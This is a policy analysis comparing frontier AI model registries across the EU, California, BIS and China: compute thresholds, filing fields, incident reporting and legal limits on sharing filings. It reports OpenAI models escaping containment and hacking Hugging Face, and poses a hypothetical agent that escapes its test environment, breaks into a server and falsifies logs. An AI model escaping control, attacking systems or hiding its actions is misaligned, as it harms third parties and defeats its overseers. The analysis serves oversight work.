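| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research that helps only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100, since it could not have picked the best ten without generating the rest.

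Reinforcement learning counts because it updates the parameters. In a typical version, the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Generating the attempts can take a lot of computing, which presumably counts too, by the same reasoning as for discarded synthetic data. The developer may leave out the computing used to train a separate scoring model, though.

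The exclusion for distillation leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house and uses it to train a smaller one. If the smaller model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate its training data, the developer can sell it in Europe without notifying the Commission. The developer would have to notify the Commission about the large model only if using it internally counted as placing it on the market.

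Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must record their assumptions. The margin is generous, but providers often have to estimate before training begins, when they cannot know exactly how long training will last or how efficiently the chips will run.

### Where the US texts are silent

Under California's SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise reads it as covering pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the law has no rule on synthetic data, distillation or merged models, and it prescribes no estimation method or margin of error.

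BIS defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". Generating the data is arguably a separate, earlier activity. The proposal also did not address the margin of error, though BIS could have asked follow-up questions of a company that reported a run.

These gaps matter for models trained with close to 10^26 operations, because their developers have a reason to read the law narrowly. A model trained with 10^27 operations would be above the threshold on any reasonable count.

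### One model, two totals

A developer pre-trains Model A with 6 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It has also used 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data for the training.

| Stage | Operations | EU | SB 53 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts, but perhaps as a separate run |
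| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 |

In the EU, pre-training alone would put Model A well above the threshold. The synthetic data changes only the figure that the developer reports.

In California, whether Model A is a frontier model depends on whether the computing used to generate its training data counts. The developer could argue that SB 53 covers computing "for the original training run" and that generating data is not training. A state official could reply that the run needed the data, so computing used to generate it was also for the run. The developer's reading seems slightly more natural to me, but neither is unreasonable. In practice, the developer would decide first, since it does not have to tell the state its computing total.

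If the developer leaves the synthetic data out of its compute count, California does not require a transparency report on Model A, and an incident involving the model would not be reportable there. On the same reading, Model A would probably fall outside the New York and Illinois laws. South Korea's reference to cumulative compute might favour including the data, but it is not clear how its ministry would count it.

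Under the BIS proposal, Model A would not have been reportable if pre-training and reinforcement learning were separate runs, because neither would have exceeded 10^26, even if the synthetic data counted.

Errors in estimating compute could also change whether a model crosses a threshold. With the 30% margin the EU allows, a reported total of 9 × 10^25 could mean a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The US laws do not specify what happens if a developer honestly estimates 9 × 10^25 and later finds that the total was above 10^26.

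Model A could also pass the threshold after its release. Even without the synthetic data, three later updates of 4 × 10^24 operations each would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26. SB 53 counts later modifications, so the third update would make Model A a frontier model. People outside the company might not notice, because that update might look no different from the first two.

### When another company fine-tunes the model

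Suppose a second company obtains Model A's parameters and fine-tunes them with 4 × 10^24 operations. This could give the model new skills or remove its safeguards, so a registry would ideally record the new version.

Under the EU guidelines, the second company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 1.1 × 10^26 is about 3.7 × 10^25. The second company used roughly a ninth of that, so it would have nothing to notify.

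The result may change if the second company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the first one used. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission then replaces the original total with 10^25, so the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24. The second company's 4 × 10^24 exceeds that limit, so the company would have to notify the Commission.

A company in this position could probably avoid the duty with a rough estimate showing that Model A took more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, three times the company's own figure. The fallback rule is therefore likely to matter mainly when the original developer has disclosed very little or the original model was only just above the EU threshold.

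If the second company did notify, it would presumably report the 4 × 10^24 that triggered the duty. An official who sorted the registry by compute might discard the entry as too small, although the fine-tuned model would be at least as large as Model A. To prevent this, the entry would need to name the original model.

Under the guidelines, control of the parameters is also an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. If the second company had fine-tuned Model A through an online service run by the first, the Commission might attribute the change to the first company.

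The result under California's law is less clear. SB 53 adds the original training run to later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". One could add the second company's 4 × 10^24 operations to Model A's full total and count the fine-tuned version as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount. The second company has used only 4% of that amount, so it would probably not be a frontier developer. The fine-tuned version could then be a frontier model for which nobody has to publish a report.

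SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for this case. According to the California Assembly, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The second company would have been below that threshold too, but it could have confirmed this by counting operations, without interpreting the word "developer".

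### How many models exceed each threshold

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. It counts versions built on the same base model as one model, which is close to how the Commission treats one provider's versions.

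Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) had numerical estimates above 10^26. Epoch considered the Grok-3 figure fairly precise but marked the Claude Opus 4 figure as speculative. It gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two may have exceeded 10^26.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that current models fall several orders of magnitude short of it. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's list. Epoch estimates that even GPT-4, released in 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25, which is about a fifth of the threshold and so less than one order of magnitude below it.

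The training compute of closed models is hard to estimate because their developers do not disclose the number of parameters or tokens. Epoch estimates some of these models' compute from their test scores, calibrating the relationship on models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, appears to come from this method. If that figure is too low by the average error, the true total is about 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the California threshold.

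There appears to be no comparable public count for 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) project how quickly the numbers may grow.

| Date | Source | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimate | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, projection | Epoch AI | No figure given here | About 30 (10 to 80) |
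| End of 2028, projection | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 2030, projection | Epoch AI | No figure given here | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges from Epoch are its conservative and aggressive scenarios, whereas those for 2028 are 90% confidence intervals. The sources are not independent, since the April 2025 estimate relies on Epoch's data. Epoch projects only "notable" models that become publicly known, so models that companies keep secret would add to its totals. Still, both sources project that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from an initial two to dozens within a few years.

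### Could a registry use the lowest threshold?

The registry could list every model above 10^25, which seems a simple way to reconcile the laws. The EU would use the whole list, and officials elsewhere would filter out models below 10^26.

The extra work would be modest. By the projection for the end of 2028, a list starting at 10^25 FLOP would be about twice as long as one starting at 10^26. A much lower threshold would add far more models. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally begins to treat a model as general-purpose. Epoch's list above 10^25 was about a tenth as long.

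Proposals for international agreements differ even more than national laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. Three of those four would require a licence or monitoring for training above a set level, which is 10^22 FLOP in one proposal and 10^25 in the other two. A registry starting at 10^25 would fit the EU's rule and the two 10^25 proposals, but would omit most of the models that the 10^22 proposal is meant to control.

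For the filter to work, each entry would need the actual total, not just confirmation that the model is above 10^25. It would also need to list the three stages separately so that each government could apply its own counting rule. If the registry recorded Model A only as 1.1 × 10^26, a Californian official could not tell that the figure included 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data. Because of the 30% margin, officials filtering at 10^26 should also ask about any model with a reported total above roughly 7.7 × 10^25.

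The more serious problem is that the registry would miss models that no law requires developers to report. If an American company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells it only in the United States, none of the five laws requires a notification, even if the registry lists models from 10^25 upwards. The list would be reasonably complete for models on sale in Europe and patchy for everything else, unless the other governments lowered their own thresholds or developers filed voluntarily.

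Officials could not reproduce China's list or the NSA's designations by filtering on compute, since neither has a compute threshold. Those governments would have to mark the relevant entries in the registry and add the models too small to be included in it.

### Does training compute still track capability?

The main objection to all these thresholds is that a model's abilities depend less and less on how much computing went into its training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three ways in which capability now comes from the use of a model after training:

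- A model can reason for longer or try a problem many times, which takes more computing at the time of use.
- Developers can connect it to tools and a memory, so that it works as an agent.
- They can compress its abilities into a small model that runs on an ordinary computer.

Ansari suggests that a model that reasons at length might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that requires 10^26 in a model that answers at once. The figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would take a model from above California's threshold to well below the EU's. None of the rules Ansari reviewed, including the EU AI Act and Biden's order, bases a duty on the computing used to run a model after training.

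Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because of reasoning models, synthetic data and frequent updates. They also admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. But they still consider training compute the best proxy available before deployment. It does better than other measures on three points: a developer can estimate it in advance, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it rises with cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply.

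Both sides regard compute thresholds as a useful first screen, and Ansari objects only to relying on them alone. A registry's trigger mostly needs to serve as that first screen. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the registry has one unnecessary entry. The entry's risk-assessment field can record what the compute figure does not show about the model's risks.

Missing a dangerous model would be worse, and the evidence on whether a compute threshold would do so is mixed. Extra reasoning usually builds on a large model instead of replacing it. Epoch thinks the reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably built on base models above 10^25 FLOP, in which case a registry would have included them. However, none of the 33 models on Epoch's list came from DeepSeek, which Erben and colleagues mention alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a developer of reasoning models. A registry that relied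 on compute alone might therefore have missed an important developer.

Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than all models above a fixed level of ability. The EU's threshold already covered more models than that in mid-2025. A developer cannot tell whether its model is in the top 20, because its rivals keep their totals secret. An authority could work out the ranking only if it also received totals for models outside the top 20, so developers would still need a fixed threshold, set below the top-20 cutoff, to know when to file.

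## Contents and formats compared: whether one record could be filled

The EU's filings could supply most of the seven fields in a listed model's record. But no scheme now in force is known to collect training locations from developers, and only the EU's is known to collect training compute.

### The seven fields, scheme by scheme

In the table, A means an authority receives the information, R means it can obtain the information on request, and P means the information is public. A dash means the scheme omits the field, and a question mark means the field is unclear. Dates have two rows because most rules treat training and release differently.

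| Field | BIS 2024 | CAISI | EU | California | New York | South Korea | China | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A | A | A, P | P | A, P | A | P | P |
| Model identity | – | A | A, P | P | P | ? | P | – |
| Training compute | A | – | A | – | – | ? | – | – |
| Training dates | A | – | – | – | – | ? | – | – |
| Release date | – | ? | R | P | P | ? | P | – |
| Location of the computing | – | – | – | – | – | ? | – | – |
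| Risk-assessment results | A | A | A, P | A, P | A, P | A | A | – |
| Contact | A | A | A, P | P | A, P | A | ? | – |

Illinois has no column because its duties closely resemble California's. The federal framework of June 2026 also has no column, because any written fields it has are secret.

A letter shows only that a scheme covers a field, not how well it does so. BIS would not necessarily have received exact compute totals or dates, and the test results Chinese officials receive mainly concern what a chatbot is allowed to say.

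The EU's R comes from the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories of the Code of Practice keep up to date and hand over when the AI Office asks. The Office must state the legal basis for each request and ask only for items that are strictly necessary. The form records how many days training took but not when it started or ended, and how much electricity the run consumed but not where.

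Under the form, the AI Office may see training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25, while national authorities see only the order of magnitude. A registry could also limit the detail for a developer that refused to send an exact total abroad. But models trained with 1.2 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations might then both appear as "10^25", even though a Californian official would want to ask questions only about the larger one.

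Some of the EU's information is public. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025) asks for the provider's contact details and a unique identifier for each model version. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through this summary.

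Test results are less accessible. Under the Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office receives the full Model Report, but the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may redact the AI Office's copy if national security law requires it. An American developer might use that exception if US officials had classified some of its model's test results.

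### A public record for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The table contains a registry record for the model, filled in from public information, and shows which confidential sources might supply more.

| Field | Public information | Where officials might find more |
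|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, United States | Nothing more needed |
| Model identity | "GPT-5.6 Sol"; no official number | EU Model Report |
| Training compute | Empty; no rule makes OpenAI publish it | EU notification |
| Dates | Limited release on 26 June 2026; approval of a broad launch reported on 8 July; training dates empty | EU documentation form, for the length of training only |
| Location of the computing | Empty | No known filing |
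| Risk-assessment results | Summary required in California if the model exceeds 10^26 operations | EU Model Report; CAISI's tests |
| Contact | A public contact channel, under the same condition; contact details in the EU training summary | EU representative, if OpenAI needs one |

The EU entries apply if OpenAI sells the model in Europe. In that case, the compute and risk fields could be filled from the EU notification and Model Report, but the location and exact training dates would remain blank.

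Because the compute field is empty, outsiders cannot tell whether California's law required OpenAI to publish a transparency report on this model.

An official would have to check even the model's name. Accounts of the June release refer to "GPT-5.6" and the OECD entry to "GPT-5.6 Sol", which could be two names for one model, or a model family and one of its members.

OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A public record for the unreleased model would be almost empty. It might contain only the developer's name and the fact that the model took part in an attack. An international office would most need a confidential filing for this model, but the EU might not have one if OpenAI had no plans to sell the model there.

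### Who receives the filings, and in what form

| Recipient | Form of the filing | What it is equipped to handle | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (export controls) | Mandatory survey; emailed notice in the 2024 proposal | Trade secrets and follow-up questions | Almost nothing from individual answers |
| EU AI Office | Documents sent through a secure portal | Technical reports, incidents and its own model evaluations | A list of models that the law requires but the Commission has not published |
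| California's emergency agency | Web portal | Urgent incidents and short summaries | Incident reports to state and federal bodies; yearly totals |
| New York's DIGIT (financial regulator) | Web portal | Company ownership and contacts | A public list of companies |
| South Korea's science ministry | Results of safety work; exact form unclear | National technology policy | No known arrangement |
| China's CAC (internet regulator) | Application with documents and test accounts | Large numbers of services and tests of their answers | Public lists with filing numbers |
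| OECD secretariat | Questionnaire | Public reports from many countries | Every report, in full |

The AI Office is the best equipped to supply model records because it has technical staff and receives both compute figures and test results. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code pointed out that the AI Office would hold "unique information" about companies' risk management. They urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets. They also wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit, so the extra work of matching foreign records might strain it.

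The OECD already works across borders and publishes everything, but it has no established channel for confidential information and cannot compel anyone to respond. The CAC could probably adapt to frontier-model records more easily than California's emergency agency, which would have to learn to assess such models.

The format determines how much work it takes to turn a filing into a record. Suppose an official wants to enter a model's release date. In a free-text report, the official must find the date and decide whether it means a limited or a general release. A survey or questionnaire puts each answer next to its question. But BIS planned to choose its follow-up questions as it went along, so two companies might have answered different ones. An email notice is quick to send and shows who sent it, but BIS wanted it only as a cue to send those questions.

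A web portal does not necessarily make filings easier to compare. The European Commission's EU SEND platform protects files in transit but does not turn their contents into comparable fields, and California's portal accepts filings that do not have to name a model.

Software can combine filings only if they follow a machine-readable schema, a fixed set of fields with, for example, one date format and one unit for compute totals. None of these schemes appears to use a common schema. The EU's documentation form comes closest, because it prescribes units and significant figures. But companies download it as a Word document, and many of the answers are descriptions of up to 400 words.

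The schemes also use different standards of accuracy. McKernon and colleagues wanted compute figures accurate to within 10%, whereas the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A registry that adopted the stricter standard could not import the EU's figures as they are, so it would need to record the margin of error with each total.

### Identifiers, versions and families

No scheme appears to use a model identifier that is recognised in another. China's filing number is the only identifier in the table that an authority issues, and it identifies a service, which may run on somebody else's model. The EU's forms have a field for a "unique identifier", but the example in the documentation form is "Llama 3.1-405B", a product name that the developer chose and could change.

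On the form, the European Commission also asks for evidence of a model's authenticity. For a downloadable model, this may be a secure hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single parameter changes the code completely, so an official can use a hash to confirm that two files are identical, but not to discover that one model is a fine-tuned version of another. For a model that people use online, the developer can give a web address instead, but could later replace the model at that address.

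A separate "model dependencies" field helps with fine-tuned models. A company that has modified a model already on the market must name the original there. An official could use that name to link the two records if both companies used the same one.

One model may produce very different paperwork in each jurisdiction. For example, a developer might use the result of one large pre-training run to build a chatbot, a coding model and a small update to the chatbot.

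- The European Commission would expect one notification, because all three come from the same run.
- California would expect a transparency report on each new model and on the update if it was a substantial modification.
- China would expect a filing for each public service that met its test of influence, if the developer offered them there.

If a registry created a record for each document, it could count one training run as half a dozen models. The registry could avoid this by giving each pre-training run a number and listing the product names, versions and national filing numbers under it. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires a unique identifier, product name, model and version in its medical device database, so that officials can trace a device throughout its life.

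McKernon and colleagues would group models into families. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by a set margin, such as 20%, in parameters, training compute or amount of training data, or if it did markedly better in tests of dangerous abilities. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. With a 20% margin, if the largest member had used 2 × 10^26 operations, a version trained with 2.2 × 10^26 would need only a name, while one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 would need a full entry. Any model released more than two years after the family's registration would start a new family.

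Registering related models as one family would save a lot of paperwork, but a developer could fine-tune a model to be much better at hacking with very little extra compute. The registry would therefore depend on capability tests, and McKernon and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that reliable tests did not yet exist. Developers would also have a reason to put unrelated models in one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would hold every model in a family to the requirements that apply to its most capable member.

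Incidents need identifiers as well. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, an online database with machine-generated summaries, has at least two entries on the Hugging Face attack. The July entry names only OpenAI as the developer of the models. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), the second entry, also mentions models from Meta and Anthropic and describes several incidents together. The OECD does not treat these summaries as its official views. A registry that imported them automatically could count the same attack twice and attribute it to the wrong companies.

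### One break-in, two definitions

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. On 1 March the agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $200,000. The developer discovers on 4 March that its model was responsible.

If the developer has signed the EU's Code and sells the model in Europe, the Code seems to require a report by 9 March. The Code allows five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", a term that includes cyberattacks. An attack on another company's server would probably count as serious, though the Code does not specify how much damage is required.

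However, the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists these from the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on the list, so the developer could argue that the Code's five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of these results, and that $200,000 of repairs is not serious damage.

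The AI Office could answer that the Code would have little reason to name cyberattacks if most of them were not reportable. This seems the better reading for a company that has signed the Code, but one that has not could rely more easily on the Act's narrower list. If the copied files contained personal data, both companies would find it harder to deny that the breach affected fundamental rights.

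California would probably receive no report, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and there is no sign that the agent deceived its developer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency agency, told a hearing in August that the real attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. But LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it "far from clear" whether the attack had triggered the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois.

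Small changes to the facts would produce different results.

| What happens | EU, for a signatory | California |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in and copies files | Probably reportable by 9 March | Probably not reportable |
| It also falsifies logs to hide this from its developer | Same | Perhaps reportable by 19 March, if catastrophic risk has materially increased |
| The developer has lost control of the agent, and the attack injures a hospital patient | Reportable by 9 March | Reportable by 19 March |

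The third row assumes that the hospital attack also counts as a serious breach but does not seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. If it did, the EU deadline would be two days.

Even when both governments receive a report, the two documents will have little in common. California's form need only include four short items, while the Code's initial report must identify the model, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The final report adds an analysis of the causes. An international office could attach the EU report to a model's record at once, but it might have to ask which model the California report concerned.

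On this evidence, OpenAI is right to complain that countries define incidents differently. A registry could reduce the confusion by recording the facts of each event separately from the laws that made it reportable. An official could then see that the first break-in in the table had happened, even though California had no report of it.

### Matching one regime's documents to another's

Some work on common templates has begun, mostly for incidents. The European Commission has separate templates for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Its *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk systems has a fixed date format, a reference number and a field for the report's status. act legal suggests that the template for general-purpose models lacks a status field. Without that field, an office might mistake the initial, intermediate and final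 reports on one incident for reports on three incidents, unless it compared the details.

The European Commission also sought to align its rules for high-risk systems with the OECD's Common Reporting Framework for incidents. If the Commission extended this work to frontier models, the OECD could receive comparable reports without creating a new form. But alignment would not determine which events a developer must report, so lists compiled from similar forms would still differ.

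Companies' safety frameworks are easier to match. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, drafted an outline of a framework and marked which items came from the EU Code or the AI Act. A company could write one document from such an outline and show each regulator where to find what it requires. This would reduce duplication, but a framework covers the whole company and would fill few fields in a record of a single model.

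The overlap between documents about individual models is less useful. California requires seven basic items in a transparency report, and four of them closely match fields in the EU's documentation form: release date, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Only the release date belongs in the registry record. The EU form includes two release dates, one for the first release anywhere and one for the release in Europe, while California requires only one.

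A developer could write one document for both governments, because SB 53 lets a company add information to its transparency report. The company could attach a single page with the EU's compute figure, the method of counting and the model's identifier. It would have to add the training dates and the data centre's location separately for the registry, because neither government's form requires them.

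## Legal limits on passing filings to other governments

An official who sends a filing abroad may be committing a crime, so a filing could contain every field of the registry record and still be useless to an international registry. Of the US federal, Californian, EU and Chinese rules, only the EU AI Act expressly provides for confidential exchange with foreign regulators, but the provision does not mention an international secretariat, the permanent staff of a body such as the OECD.

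### The Defense Production Act and the Trade Secrets Act

The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause, 50 U.S.C. 4555(d), protects information that the president deems confidential or that a company has asked the government to keep confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose this information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". BIS's survey regulations give that decision to its Under Secretary.

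The clause does not mention foreign governments. Its history suggests that a confidential transfer is a disclosure, though an official might argue that it isn't, since the public learns nothing. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph on price-control records that barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with a few exceptions. Congress deleted the paragraph in 1992, but when it wrote those words it evidently thought that an official could disclose a file by handing it to another agency. One could also infer that the main clause, which lacks those words, leaves federal agencies free to share files with each other, but it would be a much longer step to conclude that they may send the files abroad.

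A president could still authorise a transfer by making the national-defence finding. That finding would be easy to justify if an ally needed urgent warning of a dangerous training run, but harder to justify for a routine list of every large model.

The U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* covers all federal employees, including CAISI's testers and officials who receive incident reports. It bars them from revealing trade secrets, processes or confidential business statistics "to any extent not authorized by law". An employee who violates it can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must be dismissed.

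The Trade Secrets Act has no national-defence exception, but another law can authorise a disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that an agency's regulation can do this only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An internal BIS policy would therefore not be enough. A finding under the Defense Production Act presumably would be, because Congress provided for it.

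Congress has written more flexible rules. Another section of the same title, the U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure*, makes exceptions for information the parties have agreed to disclose to third parties and for disclosures in the national security interest. In 2012 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration share trade secrets from drug inspections with foreign governments that the agency had certified as able to protect them. A similar provision for AI filings would remove most of the doubt about US federal law.

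### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and security interests when they apply the Act. Articles 53 and 55 extend this protection to documents from providers of general-purpose models. According to Recital 167, confidentiality is meant to support "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

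Article 78(5) adds a route to authorities outside the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator under these conditions:

- the exchange is necessary
- it accords with the relevant international and trade agreements
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality"

In 2017 the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed a commitment that lets the FDA send the EU full reports of medicines inspections, including trade secrets. The European Commission does not appear to have a comparable arrangement for frontier-model filings.

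If the European Commission made a confidentiality arrangement with Japan, its AI Office could send Japanese regulators a notification about an American model. It probably could not send the same notification to an international secretariat, because a secretariat is not a regulatory authority of a third country. Article 78(4) of the EU AI Act preserves existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. Those rights might cover an emergency alert, but they would be a weak basis for a permanent registry.

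The Commission must also decide what is confidential. Trade-secret claims can make the Act harder to enforce (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), although Article 78 protects legitimate ones. A developer can hardly claim that the name of a model on public sale is secret, but it has a better case for withholding an exact compute total, which rivals might use to estimate its costs and methods.

### California's list of recipients

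SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them with a records request. The exemption does not forbid officials to share them, but another subdivision limits sharing. It lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services (OES) send incident and employee reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies".

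Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. They can still send a sensitive report to a listed recipient if they think the reasons are good enough.

A court would probably treat the list as complete, since the Legislature would have had little reason to name recipients if officials could add others. The best argument for a looser reading is that legislators justified the secrecy by the danger of disclosure "to the public", which a confidential transfer to a secretariat would not create. That argument is harder to make for internal-use summaries, because the list of permitted transfers leaves them out.

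OES could send an incident report to a federal agency, which could then consider passing it abroad. This route avoids California's list, but the Trade Secrets Act would still apply to the federal employee who received the report. California also could not easily sign its own binding exchange agreement, because the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to a state's agreements with foreign powers.

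### China's data and secrecy laws

Anyone can copy the lists that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes, but not the security assessments behind them. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires government bodies to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that they learn in their work, and bars them from leaking this information or unlawfully giving it to others.

The State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, covers secret matters in science, technology and economic development, among other fields. It also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause some harm if leaked. That definition could fit almost any unpublished filing. A foreign official could not reliably tell whether a particular assessment was a trade secret, a work secret or a state secret.

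Companies also may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and they need a security assessment before exporting "important data". A registry's secretariat is neither a court nor a law-enforcement agency, but a cautious Chinese developer would probably ask the government before sending it anything.

None of this makes sharing impossible. The Chinese government can approve a transfer, so the practical limit is whether it wants to.

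### Could the recipient send a filing today?

The table takes filings that each authority might hold and assumes that the developer has not agreed to disclosure.

| Filing | Could the authority send it to an international secretariat? | What would permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to BIS's January 2024 survey, marked confidential | No, without a national-defence finding | That finding, or a new federal statute |
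| EU notification with an exact compute total | Probably not | An international agreement covering the secretariat, or an amendment to Article 78 |
| Incident report to California | Probably not | An amendment to SB 53, or a treaty binding the United States |
| Internal-use summary sent to California | Almost certainly not | The same |
| Security assessment filed with the CAC | Only with government approval | Approval, probably under an agreement on secrecy |

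New York, Illinois and South Korea are missing because their rules on sharing filings with other governments are unclear. The federal framework of June 2026 is missing because it has not been published.

### The order of June 2026

Governments can also block sharing without a confidentiality rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

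Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it had most likely used its export-control regulations. These regulations let BIS send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

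Rozenshtein found this basis plausible but doubted that it could support a ban on all foreign use. Model weights are technology that a company can export, but a customer who uses a model online never receives them. Export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to such use. Rozenshtein also noted that Commerce had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

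The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Commerce let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended that access within days.

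### The dispute over British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed US official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request.

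The official's account is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. US agencies may have already finished their review of Astra, or officials may not have applied the policy consistently.

Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. The institute's director wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint took this as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request, but Anthropic did not publicly give that reason.

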